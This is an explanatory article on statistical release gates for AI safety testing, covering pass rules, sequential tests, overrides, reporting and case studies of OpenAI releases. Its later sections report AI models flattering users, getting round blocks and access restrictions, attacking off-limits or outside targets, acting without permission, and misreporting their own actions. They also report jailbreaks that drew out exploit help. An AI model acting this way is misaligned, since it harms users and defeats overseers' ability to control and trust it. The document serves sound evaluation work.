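*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) requires at least 95% of safety tests to pass. On the example's 500 attempts, that threshold would allow the baseline, which passed 96%, and block the candidate, which passed 94%. But it ignores chance variation in the observed pass rate. Even if all 500 attempts were independent, a model with a true fail rate of 4% would miss the threshold about one time in ten, and a model with a true fail rate of 6% would meet it about one time in five.

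Some developers combine all their results into one score, which can hide a safety problem. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a weighted average of up to six measures. Its most cautious weighting gives policy compliance 25%, so a system that broke policy every time could still score 0.75 if it did perfectly on everything else. Maiorano therefore makes policy a separate condition that a high score can't offset. The score also leaves out missing measures and reweights the rest. With the same weighting, a system with 0.4 for policy compliance and 0.9 for every other measure would score 0.775, but its score would rise to 0.9 if the policy test crashed. Maiorano reports missing measures next to the score, but a release gate is safer if it treats a missing safety result as a block.

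Abbas, Hassani and Awad apply the same principle to severe harms. Their framework subtracts the expected harm of ordinary failures from a system's benefits, but it caps the probability of severe failures regardless of those benefits. They also want these limits to hold for every affected group, since an average can hide a much higher fail rate for speakers of one language.

For the worst harms, such as sexual content involving children, a developer may decide that a single failure blocks the release. A person has to confirm each failure first, because the automated judge's false alarms add up over repeated attempts. A model that passes may still fail sometimes, because after 50 independent attempts without a failure, the upper confidence limit on its true fail rate is still 5.8%.

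### Pass, block or collect more data

A small test often can't show whether an agent meets the required success rate, so Bhardwaj adds "inconclusive" to the usual pass and fail. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its attempts. The result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 attempts, because the Wilson interval still includes rates below 85%, and becomes a pass after 200.

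If the developer sets a margin, the candidate passes when the whole interval for the difference lies below it, as in a non-inferiority test. The candidate is blocked when the whole interval lies above the margin, and otherwise the developer needs more data. With a margin of 2 points, the interval of 1.6 to 16.4 includes the margin, so the candidate is neither passed nor blocked yet. A stricter rule that blocks any statistically significant worsening would block it now, because the interval excludes zero. Either rule is reasonable if the developer chose it beforehand.

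The developer also has to plan any extra data beforehand, because checking the results twice gives two chances to make a mistake. A simple solution is to plan one extra batch of 100 prompts and use 97.5% intervals at both looks, which keeps the overall error rate at 5% or less. The first interval then widens to 0.6 to 17.4 points. If the second batch showed the same pattern, the interval for all 200 prompts would be 3.0 to 15.0 points, and the candidate would be blocked. If the result were still unclear, the rule should also block the candidate. Otherwise the team could keep adding prompts until the candidate passed by chance.

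A 2-point margin is very demanding for a suite of 100 prompts. If two versions are equally safe but their results differ on 10% of prompts, the candidate would pass only about 9% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need about 1,960 prompts. The developer should therefore choose the margin and suite size together, or the gate will block nearly every release, including safe ones.

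### How often a rule is wrong

A developer can calculate how often a release rule will err before using it. Suppose a 1% fail rate on a probe is acceptable and 5% is not, and the rule blocks release after any failure in 50 independent attempts. A model with a true fail rate of 1% passes all 50 with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so the rule wrongly blocks it 39.5% of the time. The rule wrongly passes a model with a true fail rate of 5% with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%.

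A team that thinks the rule has stopped a good model will want to run the test again. Engineers already do this with flaky tests, which pass or fail without any change to the software, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares tests of AI agents to them. But if the team may try three times and keep the best result, the 5% model gets through 21% of the time:

$$1-(1-0.077)^3 \approx 0.21$$

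Retries reduce the chance of blocking the acceptable model to 6.2%. A single 150-attempt test that allows up to three failures gives that model almost the same chance of passing while letting through far fewer bad models. It uses every result, whereas the retry rule discards the failed runs.

| Rule | Stops a model with a 1% fail rate | Passes a model with a 5% fail rate | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
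| No failures in 50 | 39.5% | 7.7% | 50 |
| No failures in 50, best of three tries | 6.2% | 21.3% | Up to 150 |
| At most 3 failures in 150 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 150 |
| At most 4 failures in 181 | 3.6% | 4.9% | 181 |
| Sequential test | About 3% | About 5% | About 110 (1% model) or 80 (5% model) on average |

### Adding attempts without adding errors

A sequential test checks the results after every attempt and stops as soon as they are clear enough. The classic version is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s and which Bhardwaj adapts to AI agents. It keeps a running score that compares how well the two fail rates explain the results. After f failures and s passes, the score for rates of 1% and 5% is

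$$\Lambda = f\,\ln\frac{0.05}{0.01}+s\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.99}$$

Each failure adds 1.61 to the score, and each pass subtracts 0.041. For error rates of about 5% in both directions, the developer passes the model if the score falls to −2.94 and blocks it if the score rises to 2.94. A model with no failures passes after 72 attempts. One failure delays the pass to attempt 112. Two failures in the first eight attempts block the model, as do three in the first 48.

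The test saves attempts because it can pass very good models and block very bad ones early. It takes longest when the true fail rate is in between, at about 2.5%, so the developer should set a maximum number of attempts and block the model if the test hasn't reached a decision by then. This can't increase the chance of passing a bad model, but it will block a few more good ones. The attempts also have to be independent, so each should use a different prompt, in random order. Five attempts with one prompt that the model handles badly could block it because of a single weakness.

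The number of attempts a sequential test saves depends on the case. Bhardwaj gives an example with a required success rate of 90%, in which a fixed test needs about 109 attempts and a sequential one needs an average of 52 for a good agent and 34 for a bad one. The paper's own formulas give about 190 for the fixed test and 54 for the sequential test with either agent. The sequential test still needs fewer attempts, but a developer should recalculate the figures before using them for planning.

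Newer methods let the developer stop testing at any time, without scheduling the checks in advance. *CELEUS* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, warns that an ordinary confidence interval can become invalid if people keep updating it to decide when to stop. It uses an e-process instead, which works like a bet against the claim that the model is unsafe. Suppose a gambler starts with $1. Every pass multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and every failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the true fail rate is 5% or more, the money doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality, which *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) sets out, then implies that the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20.

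The developer can therefore check the total after every attempt and pass the model once the total reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of passing an unsafe one. This takes 73 clean attempts, compared with 59 if the developer fixes the number in advance and checks only at the end.

### Making a build fail

Developers usually run such tests through continuous integration, software that builds and tests each change automatically. Each step is a program that returns a number, called an exit code, when it finishes. By convention, zero means success, and any other number stops the build. The gate can be a short script that reads the counts of attempts and failures, applies the rule and returns zero only for a pass. If the result is unclear or too many attempts ended in errors, the script should return a nonzero code and print the reason.

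The scanner garak writes those counts to its report, where a script can read them. Maiorano's readiness harness uses promptfoo, a testing tool, to stop changes that cause badly formatted output, policy violations or lower quality. Whichever tool they use, developers should check what makes it stop a build. If a single failed test is enough, the tool applies the "any failure" rule to the whole suite. A model with a true fail rate of 1% would then fail a run of 500 independent attempts more than 99% of the time, and engineers would soon learn to ignore the gate.

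### Who can override a block

Zhou argues that even well-designed tests may have little influence unless the organisation decides beforehand which results block a release, lead to further review or start an incident response. Zhou also wants different people to design, run and review the tests. Abbas, Hassani and Awad point out that a company has an interest in loose limits because they make more of its systems look acceptable. They argue that the company should not set the limits alone and should at least publish them with its reasons.

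An override should come from a named person who isn't responsible for the launch date. The record should contain the failed result, the model responses that caused it, the reason for releasing anyway, any extra safeguard, and a date by which the developer will fix the problem or withdraw the model. The log should still show the result as a block. If somebody raises the limit from 5% to 7% instead of recording an override, the release will look like an ordinary pass, and the looser limit will also apply to the next candidate.

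If the judge makes a mistake, the developer should correct it rather than override the rule. The developer should review both versions' results in the same way, then apply the rule again.

Counting overrides is also useful. If managers have overridden eight of the last ten blocks, either the limits are wrong or nobody takes them seriously.

### Planting faults to test the gate

If a release gate has never blocked anything, the model may be very safe, or the gate may not work. One way to find out is to plant a fault and see whether the gate catches it. In the study of the readiness harness, Maiorano did this with a system that used GPT-4.1 to sort support tickets. One faulty prompt lacked important safety rules, and another changed how the model sorted tickets. Maiorano tested both prompts on two collections of tickets, with 60 tickets per test, and the gate rejected all four combinations.

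The missing safety rules were easy to catch because the share of tickets handled within policy fell from 97% to zero in one collection and from 93% to zero in the other. The other fault was much harder to detect in the second collection, which consisted of IT tickets. The unchanged version had four policy violations in 60 tickets, and the published rates for the faulty version are consistent with five in 59. The faulty version's other quality scores also fell by only one or two tickets. If violations occurred at random and at the same rate in both runs, the faulty version would still have more of them than the unchanged version about 43% of the time.

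Maiorano did not report putting a harmless change through the gate, so the study can't show how often the gate blocks a good version. A gate that rejected everything would have had the same perfect record. Maiorano writes that runs with policy violations can't pass, but both unchanged versions had violations, so that rule, read literally, would have blocked them too.

The same study contains what looks like a real regression. Maiorano compared two ordinary versions of the prompt and discusses how the newer one affected speed and sorting accuracy. In the detailed results, the newer version's policy pass rate was also lower, at 89% instead of 97% on customer tickets and about 88% instead of 96% on IT tickets, averaged over three runs of 200 tickets each. This drop is as large as the one caused by the subtler planted fault on customer tickets, and larger on IT tickets. A gate is meant to catch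 unplanned changes like this, but Maiorano doesn't report a gate result for it.

A better trial would include faults of several sizes, harmless changes such as a reworded greeting in the system prompt, and runs of the baseline against itself. The developer would learn how small a fault the gate can catch and how often it raises a false alarm. If the gate blocked none of twenty harmless changes, the upper limit on the false alarm rate would still be 13.9%. Inserting known unsafe responses into the log is a quicker check, but it tests only the judge and the arithmetic, since the target never runs.

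### Four weeks behind one gate

Maiorano's self-testing study followed a release gate in daily use on a marketing assistant made of eight cooperating agents. Its developers tested the assistant 38 times over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases. The gate measured safety, task success, speed, memory of the conversation and whether answers cited evidence. A build that missed any limit went to engineers for review, and one that fell below 70% of a limit was rejected outright.

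The gate passed 36 runs, sent none for review and rejected two. Both rejections came at the start, because only half of the relevant answers cited evidence. Maiorano concludes that the gate can catch severe regressions early, and that no build it passed led to a later rejection. Maiorano also ran an ablation, removing one measure at a time and recalculating the decisions. Both rejections depended on the evidence measure, while removing the safety measure changed no decision.

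This is weak evidence about safety regressions. The safety score stayed between 96% and 100% and differed only between runs that used different numbers of tests, so there was no safety regression for the gate to catch. The limits would also have been lenient. With a limit of 95%, a build is rejected outright only if it scores below 66.5%, so one that failed 30% of its safety tests would only have gone to review.

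The study had no control group. Maiorano didn't release comparable builds without the gate or test a different gate on the same builds. He claims only that this design worked, not that it is better than others. The evidence that it worked is partly circular, because the gate's own limits determined which builds counted as severe failures.

In a check of 60 test cases, two people who didn't know the automated verdicts agreed with them on only 67% and 63% of cases. The second person's agreement was no better than chance. Some disagreement was inevitable because most of the automated rejections were for slow responses, which the reviewers couldn't see in the text. But a language-model judge also rejected nine of the 40 cases that the system had accepted, for problems such as invented features and answers that stopped too soon.

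### When the provider changes the model

A company that builds on another company's model needs a gate for updates it didn't choose. Chishti and colleagues propose that the company building on the model write a "production contract" stating how the model must behave, group its tests by type of risk, and block any update that breaks the contract in any group. For a coding assistant, they suggest that more than 95% of database tasks should pass their tests, all structured output should be correctly formatted, and no code should violate security rules.

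Their trial on Claude models supports testing each group separately. Database and login code stayed stable across versions, but the output for tasks that required a strict data format often changed. Some models added explanations when the prompt asked for code only, and one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. An average over all 25 prompts could have hidden these changes.

The trial doesn't show that the gate would make good decisions. Chishti and colleagues call it exploratory and say that they chose the limits by intuition. They ran each prompt only a few times, which is weak evidence that a task meets a 95% limit. A requirement of 100% can be too strict, since a model that gets the format right 99% of the time would meet it in only 37% of tests with 100 outputs. The trial had no control group, and the researchers didn't compare the gate's decisions with what later happened to users.

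A company can refuse an update only while the provider still offers the old version. If the provider changes the model without changing its name, the gate can reveal any problems only after customers have started using the new version. Chishti and colleagues suggest adapting the prompt, changing the workflow or switching to a fallback, then testing again. The fallback has to pass the same gate before it's needed, because there will be no time to test it then.

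## Writing the report

The report should let someone outside the team check the release decision and, with access to the model, repeat the test. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada asks evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?* to state at least the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. A release report also needs to state the release rule, the decision, and any departures from the plan.

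### From the claim to the decision

The report states its claim first because the claim determines how much evidence the reader should expect. "The candidate failed on 17 of 100 prompts and the baseline on eight" only describes the run. To say that the candidate would fail more often than the baseline on other prompts of this kind, the developer needs an interval for the difference. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that calling one model safer also requires an argument that the fail rates capture what people mean by safety.

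A report should give the counts behind its percentages. Nguyen and colleagues give the 2.7% success rate of their translation attack as 4 of 150 cases, which shows how few successes it is based on. They also admit that an earlier thesis on the same experiments left out the step that rescales the judge's two ratings. A reader of the thesis might have divided the sum of the ratings by ten instead, which would have given two ratings of 3 a score of 0.6, a failure, rather than 0.5, a pass.

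The reader also needs to know what an interval covers. NIST's statistical report AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's score on one fixed test from its expected score on similar questions. The Canadian guidance compares two models by checking whether their separate intervals overlap, which is unreliable when both models answered the same prompts.

A results paragraph for the running example could read:

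> Candidate 4.2 gave unsafe responses to more of the suite's prompts than version 4.1, the model now in use. On 5 October 2026, the developer's release team sent the 100 prompts of regression suite 3.0.0 to each version five times, with system prompt 6, a temperature of 1, a limit of 300 tokens and the output filter on. On 4.2, 17 prompts failed at least once, compared with 8 on 4.1. Twelve failed only on 4.2 and three only on 4.1. The difference is 9 percentage points, with a 97.5% interval of 0.6 to 17.4 for prompts similar to these. Of the 500 responses from each version, 30 failed on 4.2 (6%) and 20 on 4.1 (4%). Judge 2, with instructions 5, counted any score above 0.5 as a failure. In a hand-labelled sample, it flagged 45 of 50 unsafe responses and 6 of 200 safe ones. The results are not corrected for these errors. The plan required hand labels from both versions, but the sample comes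 from 4.1 only. The team repeated seven attempts that lost their connection before any text arrived, and excluded no attempts. The release rule allows an increase of up to 2 percentage points in the share of prompts that fail. The interval includes 2 points, so 4.2 stays unreleased until the planned second batch of 100 prompts is complete.

The developer could also describe the same run like this:

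> In extensive red-team testing, version 4.2 responded safely 94% of the time. The difference from the previous version was not statistically significant.

Both sentences are true, but they don't show that unsafe responses rose by half or that the number of weak prompts more than doubled. The significance claim relies on the comparison of single responses (p = 0.15), although the planned main measure was the number of prompts that failed (p = 0.035). The short version also omits the judge, which may have raised about 15 false alarms per version, and the filter, without which the model might have done worse. Most importantly, it doesn't mention that the candidate hasn't passed the gate.

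Developers can make this kind of selection harder by writing the paragraph before the run, with blanks for the numbers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends a similar form of preregistration. Under this approach, evaluators review and approve the planned experiments and a draft report before they start work with the model.

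### Comparing scores from different reports

Comparing this year's score with last year's can mislead readers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists older models beside Astra, but their scores may come from later versions of those models and so differ from the scores at launch. The card also repeats OpenAI's warning that scores found only in earlier cards are generally not directly comparable.

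Retesting the older models doesn't show how much they have changed since launch, because OpenAI may have updated both the models and the test. To separate the effects of the two, a developer would also have to run the launch versions on today's test.

Even a fresh run of every model can favour the newest one. Suppose the old and new versions both fail each of 1,000 prompts 10% of the time, and the developer builds a test from the 100 or so that the old version failed on one attempt. If the developer reuses that attempt as the old version's score, the old version fails 100% of the test and the new one about 10%. Running the old version again brings it back to about 10%. But if some of the prompts exploit weaknesses that only the old version has, a rerun won't remove the new version's advantage, and the developer would have to search the new version for weaknesses just as hard. For one of the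 jailbreak tests in the card, attacker models wrote prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says that lower scores for GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected.

Published scores can also be wrong. The Astra card appeared on 3 September 2026. On 22 September, according to its change log, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier run. The log entry gives the date and the reason but not the old scores, so readers can't tell from it how much the scores changed. OpenAI handled a change to its alignment tests more helpfully on the same day, adding a note to the main text and putting Astra's results on the updated tests in an appendix.

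A correction should include the old value, the new value, the date, the cause, and whether the new value would have changed the release decision. If a corrected fail rate would have blocked the release of a model that customers are already using, the developer also has to decide what to do about that model.

### Grades that depend on other models

Some tools also compare a model with other companies' models. The scanner garak gives each result an absolute grade and a relative one, both from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The relative grade comes from a Z-score, which is how many standard deviations the model's score is above or below the average of recently tested models. The scale assumes that the bottom 15% of models are terrible and the top 15% are great.

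A model's relative grade can therefore change even if the model doesn't. The baseline in the example passes 96% of its attempts. If the reference models average 90% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the baseline's Z-score is +1.5, meaning it is 1.5 standard deviations above their average. If the reference models average 97.5% a year later, with a standard deviation of 1 point, its Z-score falls to −1.5. A relative grade helps customers choose between models, but a regression report should use absolute counts. If it includes relative grades, it should identify the reference set and grade both versions against the same one.

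When garak combines several grades, it takes the lowest. A model with nine grades of 5 and one grade of 1 gets a 1 overall, whereas an average of 4.6 would hide the weak probe. But a low combined grade becomes more likely with more probes. If 15% of models get the bottom relative grade on each probe and the results are independent, a typical model has an 80% chance of at least one bottom grade across ten probes. Adding a probe can never raise the combined grade, so combined grades are comparable only if they cover the same probes.

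### Numbering the suite and retiring a probe

The International Network recommends three-part version numbers for tests, such as 1.0.0. The first number changes after a significant redesign, the second after additions or adjustments, and the third after bug fixes. That rule is too loose for a regression suite. If the developer added 20 prompts with a 30% fail rate to the 100 in the example, the baseline's overall fail rate would rise from 4% to 8.3%, but the version number would change only from 3.0.0 to 3.1.0. A bug fix in the scoring code could have a similar effect.

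It is safer to number a suite by what happens to its scores:

| Change to suite 3.0.0 | New version | What to do with old scores |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that could change an existing score, such as different prompts, more attempts or a new judge | 4.0.0 | Run the baseline on both versions of the suite, or rescore its saved responses if only the scoring changed |
| A new probe, reported separately | 3.1.0 | Keep them, and leave the new probe out of the old total |
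| A change that can't affect any score, such as a correction to the instructions for staff | 3.0.1 | Keep them |

A chart of fail rates should have a visible break between suite versions 3.x and 4.x and show the baseline's score on each side, so that readers can see how much of the jump came from the change in suite.

A probe is saturated when nearly every recent model passes it, so it can no longer show which of them is better. For this reason, OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads, or attempts by a user to override its standing rules). The Astra card names both tests, which matters because a reader who finds one missing might otherwise suspect that the new model did badly on it.

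A saturated probe can still catch a regression. If the baseline never fails on it, six prompts that fail on the candidate are enough for a significant result. A reasonable rule is to remove a probe from the headline figures after three releases in a row without a confirmed failure, but to keep running it before each release and report any new failure. Before removing it, the developer should run a harder replacement alongside it for at least one release. The results table should keep the old probe's name, its last score and count, the date, the reason for its removal and its replacement's name. Charts should show the two probes as separate lines, because joining them would make the model look less safe when only the test had become harder.

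### How much of the log to publish

A full log lets outsiders check nearly everything, including whether the judge was right. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that when researchers there examined complete records of AI agents doing customer service, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which accuracy scores alone would not have revealed. The researchers want NIST to treat releasing such records as a prerequisite for meaningful safety evaluation.

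Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warns that publishing every detail of a jailbreak test would give the public a step-by-step guide to attacking the model. Publication can also spoil the test, since the prompts may end up in the training data of later models. The Canadian guidance therefore distinguishes the public from trusted bodies, such as government institutes, and from the model's developer, who may need every detail to fix a weakness.

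| What the developer shares | What an outsider can check | What the outsider can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for each attempt, without the text | Counts, intervals and the paired comparison | Whether the judge was right |
| A hash of the suite, published before the run | That nobody changed the prompts afterwards, once the outsider can see the file | Whether the prompts are any good, until then |
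| Some of the prompts | What those prompts test | Whether the rest are similar |
| The full log, to an outside evaluator only | Everything in the log | Attempts that the developer never logged |

In the example, the published scores would take up 1,000 short rows, and anyone could use them to confirm that 12 prompts failed only on the candidate and three only on the baseline. The hash should cover the whole file plus a long random string that the developer keeps secret. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a short or familiar set of prompts and check the guess against the hash.

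Held-back prompts can also reveal contamination. If a later model fails 1% of the published prompts but 6% of similar unpublished ones, its training may have included the published set. The Canadian guidance says evaluators still disagree about how much to hold back, but it argues for a large share because developers can use published prompts to generate similar training data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a new NIST programme tests models on data they can't have been trained on. NIST (2026) plans to publish the dataset, task, model, metric, score and uncertainty for each result.

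Outside evaluators may not need their own copy of the log. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* describes PySyft, software that lets researchers analyse private data without seeing or receiving it. Evaluators could use it to recalculate fail rates, but somebody still has to read responses to check the judge. For most developers, the best approach is probably to publish the scores and the hash and let an independent evaluator read a random sample of the full log.

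### Duties and advice

Most official guidance on reporting is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, an initial public draft from January 2026. The draft is for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, and one of its three parts covers analysis and reporting. According to the Princeton researchers, the draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for each test item as well as totals, and qualify their claims. It lists releasing transcripts only as an emerging practice.

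The International Network's guide builds on that draft. It advises evaluators to keep the full logs of both the model and the judge, and to record the model version, provider, code version and settings. But it explicitly leaves out red-team testing and the interpretation of results, so a developer has to adapt the advice.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by carrying out and documenting adversarial tests. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that this would cover only about five to 15 providers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2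 August 2026.

The code is optional. Providers can follow it to meet the Act's requirements or show compliance in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but those that sign take on more specific commitments. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats evaluation as part of a model's entire life cycle, so a single report at launch isn't enough. The International Network notes that the chapter's Appendix 3 requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity (whether the results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that signatories must have independent external evaluators assess their models, unless a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

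The EU AI Act requires providers to have technical documentation that includes evaluation results, but they don't have to publish it and must give it to the authorities only on request. A company that builds a chatbot on another provider's model usually has no duties under Article 55, although its contracts or industry rules may still require a test report.

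## What release tests have caught and missed

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update had done well in the company's release tests, but OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

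### GPT-4o and the missing test

OpenAI had tested the update with sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares their reactions.

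Results on the test sets generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the scores and the user response than to these vague impressions, and released the update. It later called the release the wrong decision.

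The A/B test was limited evidence because OpenAI's A/B tests count users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the model's training rewards. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for the user. OpenAI also suspects that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined to produce the sycophancy, an effect that testing them one at a time would have missed.

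OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It had mostly used its tests of hallucination and deception to track progress. Now those problems, along with unreliability and a bad "personality", can block a launch even if the A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measurement or testers' impressions. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, let some users opt in to an early trial of certain models, and list known limitations even for small updates.

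The new rule closes the gap that let the update through, but it's hard to apply consistently because "slightly off" has no threshold and almost every new version will bother somebody. One solution is to turn the impression into a test before launch. OpenAI could have written 100 conversations in which a user announces a bad decision, sent them to both versions, and asked people who didn't know which version wrote each answer to mark the flattering ones. Users and staff noticed the problem within three days of release, so a test of that size would probably have found it.

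### GPT-6 Astra and the attacks it had not met

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI ran regression tests using jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. It tested the model together with its safeguards and found no material regressions. Systematic variations on known cybersecurity attacks also produced no successful exploits on the benchmark it used. But red-teamers searching for new techniques found jailbreaks that the regression tests had missed and that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI then added protections against them.

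OpenAI's red-teamers had advantages over outside attackers. They could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, and one measured part of the automated work used about 200,000 GPU hours. Four outside companies also tested the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The system card doesn't say how many old jailbreaks OpenAI reran, or how many times, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on how often those jailbreaks still work.

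OpenAI gives much more detail about a separate test, which used a fixed set of attacks on the model without its outer safeguards. The table shows the share of attacks that got unsafe help from each model, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Topic of the attack | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 88.5% (85.1–91.7) | 94.2% (91.9–96.4) | 2.7% (1.3–4.4) |
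| Biology, severe | 87.9% (84.5–91.2) | 89.7% (86.5–92.6) | 1.8% (0.5–3.2) |
| Violence, moderate | 77.7% (73.5–81.9) | 78.4% (74.3–82.4) | 5.3% (3.2–7.5) |
| Violence, severe | 62.0% (57.0–66.9) | 51.7% (46.7–56.8) | 1.7% (0.5–3.1) |
| Cybersecurity | 43.0% (37.9–48.1) | 41.0% (35.9–46.1) | 8.5% (5.6–11.6) |

The intervals rule out chance as an explanation for Astra's lead, but not the advantage that a newer model has on prompts aimed at its predecessors. OpenAI had also trained Astra to withstand automated attackers, which could explain part of the lead. If the same attackers had written the whole test, a low fail rate might have shown only that Astra had learned to refuse their style of prompt.

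OpenAI guarded against this by taking half of the prompts in each category from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. That is a good design, but the figures above combine the two halves. Astra failed on 8.5% of the cybersecurity attacks. If those failures were split evenly, its robustness carried over well to the unfamiliar attacker. If they all came from the unfamiliar half, Astra failed on 17% of those prompts and none of the others. Separate rates for the two halves would show which case is closer to the truth.

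Another test used attackers that converse with the model and adapt to its answers. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the n attempts allowed. OpenAI reports that Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite different from those used in training.

### Tests before internal use

Companies normally run release tests before customers get a model, but a model that can act on its own may do damage earlier, during internal use. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI afterwards introduced alignment tests (tests of whether a model stays within what people have authorised) that can block internal use. Astra also went through a period of restricted use before it became widely available to staff as a coding agent. The system card describes these controls but gives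 no pass marks.

Three of the alignment tests in the card compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, both at their maximum reasoning effort.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol failed | GPT-6 Astra failed |
|---|---|---|
| A second model has blocked an action; does the agent try to get round the block? | 5% | 0% |
| The agent meets an access restriction; does it look for another way through? | 64% | 19% |
| The assigned hacking task is nearly impossible; does the agent attack a planted, off-limits target? | 55.4% | 0% |

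OpenAI wrote the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model can't have trained on them. When OpenAI ran a slightly revised version of the first test, Sol's failure rate rose from 5% to 7.3%, while Astra still had no failures. OpenAI cautions that zero failures in these tests doesn't mean the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

A test by UK AISI soon supported that caution. It simulated difficult cybersecurity tasks in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 simulated runs, and in two of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that UK AISI found Astra more likely to carry out such attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Astra had done better than Sol in OpenAI's tests of obeying restrictions. Both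 results can be right because the tests cover different situations, but a developer with only one of the two suites would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about whether Astra was an improvement.

Astra also had a regression that OpenAI accepted. Its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does. OpenAI released it mainly because the alignment tests showed better behaviour, and says it won't accept further decline beyond a limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment. The argument is reasonable but a little circular, because written reasoning is one of the main ways to check whether good behaviour in a test is genuine, and the good test results are harder to trust when that reasoning reveals less.

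### A release that didn't happen

According to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026), OpenAI said on 28 September that it had dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it misreported its own actions.

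Mint, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, writes that GPT-6.1 sometimes continued tasks without asking for permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. It was less prone to what Jain called "laziness", giving up when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI faced a trade-off because persistence helps an agent finish hard tasks but also makes it more likely to push past a limit. A test suite that measured only how many tasks the model finished would have shown an improvement.

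The cancellation of GPT-6.1 is a rare public example of a developer dropping a release because of a regression. In May, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Instant despite two statistically significant declines. The cancellation also fits the rule OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update, when it promised to treat deception, among other problems, as a reason to block a release. But the press accounts give no failure rates, sample sizes or limits, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short, or whether it was blocked by a written rule or by managers' judgement.

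Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers its performance on professional work but gives no scores on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed. Those scores would be the most useful evidence that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

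Users showed within days that the GPT-4o tests had missed something, but nobody will find out what GPT-6.1 would have done in public, so nobody can check whether blocking it was necessary. Developers can discover that they released a harmful model much more easily than that they blocked a safe one. Because all of these cases come from OpenAI, they are also weak evidence of how often other developers' tests catch regressions.

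### Forecasting behaviour in use

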